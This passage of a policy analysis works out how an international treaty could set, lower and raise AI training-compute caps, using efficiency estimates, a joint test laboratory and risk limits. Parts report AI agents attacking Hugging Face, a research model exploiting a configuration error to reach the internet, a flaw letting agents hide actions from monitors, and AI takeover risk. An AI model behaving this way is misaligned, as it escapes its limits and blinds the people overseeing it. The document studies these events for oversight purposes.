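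These savings were far too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. So Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at different sizes. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the Transformer needed about 6 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending that trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of 2023 models, gave a 352-fold advantage. Including the other improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The total relies on extrapolating across about five powers of ten, so a small error in the slope would change it a great deal.

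| Source | Method | Period | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Fit to loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Ablation and scaling experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Depends on a long extrapolation |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Fit to benchmarks | Models up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each level | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a guess of 20 |
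| Patel and Han | Retraining | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65, within the experiment |

Other work from 2026 hasn't narrowed the range. Ho's best guess, including training after the main run, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes threefold in a calculation it describes as conservative, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold.

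### Why the estimates differ

Scher's figure is high partly because it measures catch-up, the fall in the compute needed for an ability some model already has. Frontier progress is the rise in the best ability anyone can reach that comes from better methods. Catch-up is probably faster, since followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leading model's output.

The rate a treaty needs depends on where it sets the cap. MIRI's cap is below the training compute of many existing models, so a developer at the cap would be trying to match capabilities that already exist, and the catch-up rate applies. A cap above all existing models would need the frontier rate, which is harder to estimate because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with more compute than anyone used on them.

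Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, is a large part of catch-up. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, a gain of more than thirtyfold if the larger model's compute isn't counted. In 2025 Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate where they could identify them, while Scher included them. A treaty that lets existing models stay in use should also count distilled models, unless it forbids training on the existing models' output.

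Better training data also makes algorithmic efficiency harder to measure. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the later Qwen3, whose training data included vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that. The measured gain is therefore partly real progress at useful tasks and partly just the result of practice on test-like questions.

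Models can also make up for less training compute by using more compute on each answer. Scher gives an example from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B only seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, which made it more expensive to run than the older, larger one. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this kind of reasoning gave early reasoning models a gain equivalent to about ten times more training compute. A test that ignored the compute used per answer would count the reduction in training compute as a pure saving.

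Even estimates that agree may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with similar halving times. The 2024 estimate for pre-training is eight months, a guess by Dario Amodei is six months, and an estimate based on the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, is seven and a half months. Their agreement is weaker support for "threefold a year" than it first appears.

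The choice of reference method can matter as much as any of this. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the last, and all using a technique that halves the compute needed at any size. The gain over an ordinary Transformer is always twofold, so by that measure efficiency isn't improving. But the gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the models get bigger. The treaty should therefore name its reference method and never change it.

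### A joint test laboratory

The parties could avoid most of these disagreements by measuring the gain at the cap in a laboratory they run together. No such laboratory exists, but it could use much of the procedure from Patel and Han's experiment.

At signing, the laboratory would train a reference model with the best available methods and exactly the compute the cap allows. Each year, the parties would deposit newer training recipes, including code, data and settings. The laboratory would use each recipe to train models from scratch with several smaller amounts of compute, and find how much compute the recipe needs to match the reference model.

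Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the reference model scores 52%. A new recipe scores 49% with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and 55% with 4 × 10^23. It should therefore reach 52% at about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a 3.5-fold efficiency gain, approximately.

This would be fairly cheap at a low cap, such as 10^24 FLOP. MIRI assumes that a run of that size costs about a million dollars. Testing a recipe with 1, 2, 4 and 10 × 10^23 FLOP, three times each to average out chance, would then cost about five million dollars, not counting staff and security. The laboratory could measure the gain directly at the cap, without the long extrapolations that weaken the published estimates. At a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same programme would cost about half a billion dollars for each recipe, and the parties might have to extrapolate after all.

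**The task set.** The tasks should be hard enough that the reference model gets about half of them right, because models that score near 0 or 100% are hard to compare. They should cover the abilities that worry the parties, such as automating AI research. Each party could write half of a large secret pool of tasks. The laboratory would draw that year's tasks from the pool after the recipes had been deposited. The rules would limit the compute a model may use for each answer and count all training, including fine-tuning, towards its total.

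The laboratory could use the same test set for, say, five years, because a permanent set would become too familiar and yearly changes would make the results hard to compare. It would keep the reference model, so it could then run that model on a new set and continue the measurement from there.

The treaty also has to specify how to combine the results. Scher got 16-fold or 57-fold from the same data, depending on the type of average. A median is safer when there are few models and some are outliers. The laboratory should also train a model again with the winning recipe and use only the second result, because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck.

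On a fixed date each year, the laboratory would publish the scores, the compute used, the variation between repeated runs and the resulting efficiency gain. It would not publish the training recipes, because that would give everyone the more efficient methods that the lower cap was meant to offset. Observers from each party could inspect and repeat any run on site but could not take copies, and the laboratory would delete the trained models afterwards.

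Secrecy would be imperfect because the observers would remember some of what they saw, and outsiders would learn from the published gain that a better method exists. Parties might respond by depositing only their second-best recipes, and the measurement can't prevent that concealment by itself.

**Disputes.** A party would have thirty days to object to a particular run, task or compute count. The laboratory would repeat the disputed work with observers from both sides. If the new result fell within the published margin of error, the original would stand. Otherwise, the laboratory would use the average of all the runs. A panel with equal numbers from each side and a chair from a third country would have ninety days to settle questions that can't be resolved by repeating the work, such as whether the training data contained the test questions. The published figure would apply in the meantime.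 The panel should also be able to correct the definition of a FLOP, so that the parties aren't left with a bad unit, as American officials were with MTOPS.

This arrangement is attractive mainly because neither government would have to trust the other's figures. But both would have to put valuable methods in a shared building, which could easily be too much to ask of the United States and China at present.

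### What the monitored band could add

MIRI's draft already contains a second source of data, the monitored, declared training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Monitors would probably check these runs against a "whitelist" of techniques that existed before the agreement.

MIRI designed the band and the list for enforcement, but both could also help show whether efficiency was changing. Inspectors already know how much compute each declared run uses. If they also ran the treaty's tests on every finished model, they could plot score against compute and see whether models trained under the agreement followed the same curve as older ones. A model well above the curve would suggest an unlisted technique, better data or distillation. The laboratory could then retrain the model from its declared recipe to check whether the recipe accounted for its score.

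A shift in the curve can justify a closer look, but inspectors shouldn't treat it as proof of cheating. Ho and colleagues tested a method for spotting sudden acceleration in AI progress. Under realistic conditions, it detected a simulated doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

The list would be hard to write. It would need to cover data as well as algorithms, since Patel and Han found that data accounted for most of the savings. MIRI expects its research restrictions to limit improvements in data quality only "to some extent". Developers could also find new combinations of permitted techniques, and the ablation experiments show that a combination's effect is difficult to predict from the effects of its parts. A permitted technique might look useless in small runs but work well in larger ones. So efficiency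 could keep improving for a while even if everyone followed the list.

The band would also miss smaller training runs and any hidden group of chips.

### Why past trends may not hold

Writing a historical rate, such as threefold a year, into the treaty would be cheaper than the laboratory, but that rate might not hold under a cap. All the historical rates come from a period when the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and most research was legal. A cap would end that growth, and an agreement like MIRI's would also ban much of the research.

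If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a fixed compute cap could slow efficiency progress considerably. They estimate that 88% of the efficiency gain up to 2023, measured in powers of ten, came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Developers got more from these changes each year largely because they kept using more compute. A fixed cap would prevent that and make it harder to discover new methods that only work at large scale.

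*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only while compute keeps growing. If that growth stopped, capabilities would eventually stop improving too. It also suggests that researchers with limited compute might get better at small training runs, as university laboratories do to some extent today.

Evidence about training data could support either prediction. Epoch AI notes that AI improved over the year before its 2026 article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. People can improve data without large training runs. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, suggests that automated researchers could do this work by trial and error. But most of the data sets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same collection of web pages, and filtering it again can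 bring only limited gains.

The evidence doesn't settle which effect would be stronger, so a rate fixed at signing could be far too high or far too low. An annual measurement would correct for a change in the pace of legal research within about a year, but it wouldn't detect secret research. If a research ban stopped everyone except one hidden programme, the recipes deposited at the laboratory would hardly improve, and the measured gain would stay close to one while that programme needed less and less compute.

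## Setting how fast the cap falls

Once the parties have a figure for the efficiency gain, they need a rule that turns it into a legal limit. The basic rule is

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) / *g*^*t*

Here *C*(0) is the starting cap, *g* is the yearly efficiency gain and *t* is the time in years. The table applies the formula to a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP, with four values of *g* from the published estimates.

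| *g* | Cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until the cap is 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 |

The last column is log 100 / log *g*. Starting the cap at 10^25 would delay its fall to 10^22 by only 2.1 years if *g* is 3, and by ten months if *g* is 16.

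At MIRI's figure of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, the two-year cap for *g* = 60 would ban any training run that cost more than about $280.

The treaty should count time from the day the parties choose *C*(0). If they agree on 10^24 and then take eighteen months to ratify the treaty, a cap that starts at 10^24 on entry into force is 5.2 times too loose at *g* = 3. If the treaty counts from the day they chose the number, the cap starts at 1.9 × 10^23.

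### What a wrong rate costs

If the treaty assumes a yearly gain of *g* but the real gain is *r*, the effective compute allowed at the cap changes by a factor of (*r* / *g*)^*t* over *t* years. For example, if the treaty assumes a gain of 3 and the real gain is 6, the cap is eight times too loose after three years. If the real gain is 16, the cap is about 150 times too loose.

The opposite mistake, assuming 16 when the true figure is 3, makes the cap 150 times too tight. Developers could then legally train only models no more capable than those 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP could have produced at the start. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, so the treaty would ban models that hardly anyone considers dangerous.

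The two mistakes are the same size, but setting the cap too loose is harder to correct. The parties can relax a cap that is too tight, though by then they will have gone without useful models and some governments may have lost patience. If the cap is too loose, somebody may train a dangerous model, and lowering the cap afterwards doesn't get rid of it. *The Closing Window* calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. This is a good reason to guess high when choosing *g*.

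The parties can also check the rate while the cap is falling. Ho and colleagues tested their estimates by directly observing how much less compute a given capability needed over time and how much capability rose for a given amount of compute. A treaty body could adapt the second test. If the cap is falling at the right speed, the best model that developers can legally train each year should be about as good as the previous year's. If these models keep getting better, *g* is too low.

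A constant *g* may also be wrong because, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the gain depends on the size of the run. A rate estimated from very large runs could then lower a cap too fast once the cap reaches 10^23 or 10^22.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, so a falling cap probably won't sharply reduce *g* by itself. The paper examined how many past innovations in a catalogue researchers could still have discovered under a given cap, and even doubling the cap changed the number fairly little. Research is using more compute over time, though. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation that needs a significant amount of compute will take about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might then slow progress somewhat.

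### Where inspectors lose sight of the hardware

A cap works only if inspectors can find the computers that could be used to break it. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Running at half its maximum speed, a cluster of that size would need 730 days to reach the starting cap, but only about a week once the cap has fallen to 10^22.

If a cluster can do *S* FLOP a day and its owner can hide a run for *T* days, the owner can break any cap below *S* × *T*. For 16 H100s, *S* is about 1.4 × 10^21. A run hidden for 90 days reaches 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the cap falls below that after 1.9 years at *g* = 3 or nine months at *g* = 16. A run hidden for a year reaches 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the cap falls below that within eight months even at *g* = 3.

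Several clusters could also work together over the internet. Ten of them would need 73 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, plus any time lost exchanging data. Hardware is also getting cheaper, so more people can afford such a cluster. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced models, estimated that by 2028 it would cost only $1 million to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, which then cost over $150 million.

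A treaty has more time if it leaves a wider gap between the cap and what the largest unmonitored cluster can do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals. Two of them would set the cap at 10^27 FLOP, but one would start monitoring clusters at 10^17 FLOP per second (roughly 100 H100s) and the other at 10^18 (roughly 1,000). A cluster just below the monitoring threshold would need about 317 years to reach 10^27 FLOP under the first proposal and 32 years under the second. At *g* = 3, the cap would fall to what such a cluster can do in one year after 5.2 years under the first and 3.1 years under the second, compared with eight months under MIRI's proposal. But both would start with a cap a thousand times higher than MIRI's, which would allow much more capable models.

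Choosing a low *g* doesn't avoid the problem, because the compute needed for a dangerous model falls just as fast whatever *g* the treaty uses. A slower schedule only keeps the legal cap above the level where inspectors lose track.

The parties then have three choices. They can monitor smaller clusters, restrict research, or admit that the cap no longer works.

**Smaller clusters.** To keep an unmonitored cluster two years from the cap, the parties would have to divide the permitted cluster size by *g* every year. At *g* = 3, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. At *g* = 16, it would fall to one after a year. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to drop to eight, but halving it gains three months at *g* = 16 and less than eight months at *g* = 3.

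Inspectors would find this hard. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes from similar arithmetic that monitoring has to cover a lot of compute from the start or keep expanding. Eventually it would have to include ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

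**Limits on research** reduce *g* itself, so they could gain far more time. If they cut *g* from 3 to 1.5, the cap would take 11 years to reach 10^22 instead of 4.2. If they cut *g* to 1.2, the cap would take 25 years.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research. They propose having inspectors interview these people, along with protections for whistleblowers. According to *The Closing Window*, governments would need some limits of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. The paper also describes how the limits could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and a government that won't open its military data centres to inspectors probably won't open a classified research programme either. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers would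 achieve much less.

**Admitting that the cap no longer works.** The treaty could name a floor, such as 10^22, below which the cap won't fall automatically, and require the parties to meet well before the cap reaches it. If the cap falls by a factor of *g* each year, two years' warning means meeting while the cap is still *g*^2 times the floor. That is 9 times the floor at *g* = 3 and 256 times at *g* = 16. A cap that starts at 10^24 is only 100 times the floor, so at the faster rate the meeting would already be overdue when the cap took effect.

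At the floor, the cap would still stop large companies from training large models openly, but it would no longer prevent someone from secretly training the models it was meant to rule out. The parties would then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. *The Closing Window* warns that this may be prohibitively difficult, because a model that takes 10,000 chips to train may run on just a few.

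### A timetable, an index, or an index with limits

The simplest schedule is a fixed timetable, with *g* written into the treaty. Companies know years in advance what they may train, there is no measurement to manipulate, and the cap keeps falling even if the governments stop speaking to each other. The drawback is that negotiators have to choose *g* once, from estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

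Using a measured index corrects the rate at which the cap falls, but a measurement error immediately makes the cap wrong. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a looser version, in which a panel of experts would revise the limit when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. This is sensible, but the panel could act only after such a model existed and its developer had disclosed it. The paper leaves the choice of tests to further research.

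A review without an automatic step can easily stall. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its 10^25 threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, had proposed regular reviews. It recommended using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a fixed level of capability is hard to follow as efficiency improves. That works for a reporting threshold, which can rise with the leading models, but a cap has to follow capability despite the difficulty.

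The third option is an index with a limit on each step. For example, the cap could fall at most eightfold a year, with any remaining reduction carried over to the next year. One faulty result then does less damage, and companies know the largest cut they could face in a year. If the laboratory published no result, the cap would fall by a default amount, such as threefold, so a party couldn't stop the cap from falling by obstructing the tests. But the cap can't keep up if progress is faster than the limit. If the real gain is 16-fold a year and the limit is eightfold, the cap becomes twice as loose every year.

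### An error discovered in the second year

Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and the first year's measurement gives *g* = 3. In the second year, better tests show that efficiency has been improving sixfold a year since the treaty began. The third year's measurement again gives *g* = 6.

| Anniversary | Correct cap | Fixed timetable (*g* = 3) | Measured index | Index limited to eightfold steps |
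|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Second | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| Third | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 5.2 × 10^21 |

Under the measured index, the cap has to fall twelvefold on the second anniversary, sixfold to account for the year just ended and twofold to correct for the year before. The limited index allows only an eightfold cut, so the cap is 1.5 times too loose that year and about 1.1 times too loose the next. Under the timetable, the cap is eight times too loose by the third anniversary.

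A drafter could easily make the mistake of applying the new rate only from the second year onwards. This would set the cap at 5.6 × 10^22 and then 9.3 × 10^21, and it would stay twice as high as it should be for as long as the treaty lasted. The formula should therefore divide the original cap by the total gain since the start, not last year's cap by last year's gain. If progress really had been threefold in the first year and only then sped up, the total gain would be 18 instead of 36, and 5.6 × 10^22 would be correct.

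The revision could also be wrong. If the true rate had been 3 all along, the measured index would have made the cap four times too tight on the second anniversary. But the parties wouldn't need to raise it. If they left it at 2.8 × 10^22, the correct cap would fall to that level about three months after the third anniversary. With the limited index, the error would disappear before the third anniversary.

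I would still choose the limited index, despite its short delay in correcting a real error.

 

### Review interval, lag and margin

The cap stays fixed between steps while efficiency improves, so it loosens in effect. With yearly steps, it loosens by a factor of 3 before the next step if *g* is 3, and by a factor of 16 if *g* is 16. Quarterly steps reduce these factors to 1.3 and 2. They also give developers less reason to rush a training run through before the cap falls. But each round of tests costs millions of dollars, and over three months the real change may be smaller than the measurement error. Yearly steps seem adequate if *g* is 3, but not if it is 16.

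Testing also takes time. If the laboratory needs six months to test the recipes, publish the result and settle disputes, the new cap is half a year out of date when it takes effect. With a lag of *L* years and an interval of *I* years, the cap is too loose by a factor of *g*^(*L* + *I*) just before the next step. With a six-month lag and yearly steps, this factor is 5 at *g* = 3, 15 at *g* = 6 and 64 at *g* = 16. With a three-month lag and quarterly steps, it falls to 1.7, 2.4 and 4 for the same values of *g*.

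The parties can correct for this by setting each cap at the level that will be needed on the date of the next step, assuming the latest measured rate continues. The cap is then slightly too tight at first and about right by the time of that step.

The main reason for a further safety margin is that a forecast doesn't cover sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A cap set 7.2 times lower would absorb another such jump, but it would also reach 10^22 sooner, by 1.8 years at *g* = 3. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "substantial safety margin" because capability tests are imprecise, but they don't give a figure. MIRI's 10^24 already includes some room for better algorithms, so a drafter who starts from that number and adds a full margin would count part of it twice.

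Rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a cap by a factor of up to 3.2, which is more than a year's progress at *g* = 3. Rounding down to two significant figures keeps the error below 10%. Each new calculation should start from the previous unrounded number so that errors don't build up.

### Emergency cuts

A yearly schedule is too slow if progress suddenly accelerates, so the treaty needs a way to cut the cap between scheduled reductions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a possible trigger, designed for a company whose AI systems are speeding up its own research. The company crosses the threshold when its models' capabilities improve at least five times faster than a baseline rate, measured over at least three months. If it releases models more than once every three months, the formula compares the newest one with a model at least three months older. The minimum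 period keeps one unusually good release from triggering the threshold.

A trigger at five times the normal speed is probably too high for a treaty. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so if capability at a fixed amount of training compute improves five times faster, the yearly efficiency gain rises from 3-fold to 3^5, or 243-fold. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall about fourfold in the three months before the trigger could apply. A trigger at twice the normal speed would catch a rise in the yearly gain from 3-fold to 9-fold, but it would also produce more false alarms.

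False alarms are tolerable if the cut is temporary. A fourfold cut that lasted 90 days would delay some training runs while the laboratory repeated its tests. Similarly, MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Thirty days may be too short to repeat the tests, so the two governments might have to decide before they knew whether the alarm was real.

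## Deciding when a cap may be raised

When an emergency cut lapses after thirty days, the cap only returns to its previous level. Raising a cap above its scheduled level is a bigger step because it lets developers train models that the treaty previously prohibited. No government has loosened a compute cap based on evidence of safety. The closest evidence comes from treaty drafts, proposals, and AI companies' decisions to pause and restart their own training.

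When a cap is supposed to fall every year, skipping a cut also loosens the limit. If efficiency has tripled since the last cut, skipping the next one should require the same evidence as tripling the cap would if efficiency had not changed.

### "Compelling evidence" in Miotti's draft

Miotti's draft doesn't define the "compelling evidence" of safety that would let its international agency lift the moratorium. It doesn't specify any tests or what chance of failure is acceptable, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the same results are compelling.

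The agency would also be judging its own work, since the same article makes it responsible for researching how to control very powerful AI. Staff who had spent ten years on that research would have an incentive to find it convincing. A separate panel could make the judgement instead, though the draft doesn't provide for one.

The preamble adds a second condition, that the necessary national and international governance measures are in place, but Article VI omits it. A preamble normally guides how lawyers read a treaty but doesn't bind anyone by itself, so a drafter who wants this condition to be binding should put it in Article VI.

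Article VI also sets a standard of evidence only for lifting the moratorium altogether. The agency could raise the threshold from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP without meeting any such standard, and it would face this kind of decision most often.

### A safety case for a named system

A treaty could call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and defines them in terms of deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers the decision to develop a system. A compute cap needs this wider definition because development includes training.

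Suppose a company wants permission to train a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP when the cap is 10^24. The model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it. The company would have to base its case on tests of smaller models, a forecast of what the larger one could do, and evidence that the data centre's defences would hold if the forecast proved wrong. Inspectors could rerun the tests, compare the company's earlier forecasts with what happened, and try to break through the defences.

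A false pass would become apparent when the model did something the safety case had ruled out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which limited use by the company's own staff revealed failures in a model trained for long tasks that existing tests had missed. Because OpenAI could still withdraw the model, it was able to pause access, write new tests, add monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restore limited access.

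In 2025, the companies mostly promised such arguments in their safety plans rather than making them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Bodies inside the companies, such as Anthropic's board and Google DeepMind's safety councils, had the final say.

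On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

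Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block further work. They should also store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the pre-training that a compute cap mainly restricts or the use of the finished model.

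Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought that full adoption would put the industry far ahead of current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he also wanted an attempt at harmful behaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This rule would be useful in a treaty because failed attempts are much more common than disasters and inspectors could learn from them sooner.

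By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced. Seven weeks is a short time to reach a north star, so the term "safety case" may now cover something less demanding. OpenAI requires a safety review before its employees can use a model that has been in research, and another before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. A treaty would need reviewers who don't work for the developer.

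### A research milestone

The parties could instead wait for a particular scientific advance. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed this for the industry on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that companies should compare models by log-perplexity, the same prediction error, or loss, that Ho and colleagues used to measure efficiency. Companies would commit not to go below an agreed level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

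His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. To check such a milestone, an outside laboratory could build models with known bad habits, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many of the bad ones the new monitor caught. If the monitor passed by mistake, records from another source, such as a data centre's network logs, would eventually show misbehaviour it had missed. But Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) pointed out, citing Reuters.

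A milestone also concerns a method rather than a particular model. A monitor that works on models trained with 10^24 FLOP may fail on those trained with 10^25, and Pachocki himself expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models become more aware of being tested. The laboratory would therefore have to repeat its trials after every increase in the cap.

OpenAI's figures give some idea of how far a cap could safely be raised at a time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* puts GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity that it called transformative, and it hadn't been obvious beforehand that they would appear there. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing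 for them. This is a strong argument for raising the cap in small steps, since even the people with the best data can't predict which abilities the next step will bring.

A limit on perplexity, unlike a compute cap, doesn't need recalculating if better methods let a developer reach 0.70 with a tenth of the compute. However, Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also measured its models on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems about right.

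Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, publicly took up the idea in a post on 30 November. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and the limits could rise as people become more capable and confidence in safety measures grows. This amounts to conditional loosening, since developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce the limits and what governments would do.

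### A record of safe operation

Another possible condition for raising the cap is a long enough period without serious incidents. Inspectors would count escapes from containment, unauthorised actions and failures of monitoring.

The clean period would have to be very long to be strong evidence of safety. Suppose the treaty requires 95% confidence that the chance of a serious escape is below 1% a month for each company. If there have been no escapes, the inspectors would need about 300 company-months of records, because 0.99^300 is just under 0.05. Three companies would take more than eight years to accumulate that many, and by then they would have replaced their models many times.

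Shorter records can mislead. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In September, another of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training again. Training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had attacked the new defences and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

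Each time, the company set its own condition and decided for itself when it had met that condition. Outside reviewers, however, found problems without waiting for an accident. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the nonprofits that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. A treaty should require outside reviewers to verify a repair before it counts as evidence for raising a cap.

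### A limit on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's proposal for pacing American companies would limit estimated risk directly. Several outside assessors would each estimate the chance that a company causes a catastrophe over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a limit. A treaty could adapt this by letting the parties raise a cap if the estimated risk at the new level stayed below the limit.

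The example limit is roughly 1% a month for each company. The AI Futures Project doesn't show the calculation, but we can reconstruct it from the project's assumptions. It assumes that the dangerous period, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, would last 1.5 years at full speed. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time would be 75%, and the regime would cut it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies would be at the frontier.

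Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If the monthly risk *p* is constant and independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)^54. Setting this equal to 60% gives *p* = 0.94%, or roughly 1%. By the same method, the full-speed risk of 75% comes to 2.5% a month.

The weakest assumption is that the dangerous period lasts 18 months. It would last that long at full speed, but the regime is meant to slow companies down. If the period stretched to three years and each company stayed at 1% a month, the total risk would be 66%, not 40%. Over a ten-year treaty, it would be 97%. To keep the total to 10% over ten years, the parties would have to limit each company to about 0.03% a month. The treaty therefore needs to limit total risk as well as monthly risk, or it could permit more risk when it lengthens the dangerous period.

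The AI Futures Project calls even its own limit, a 1% risk per month of permanently losing human control, "enormously high" in one sense. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times that rate for each hour a company operates. The group nonetheless thinks 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is improving very quickly.

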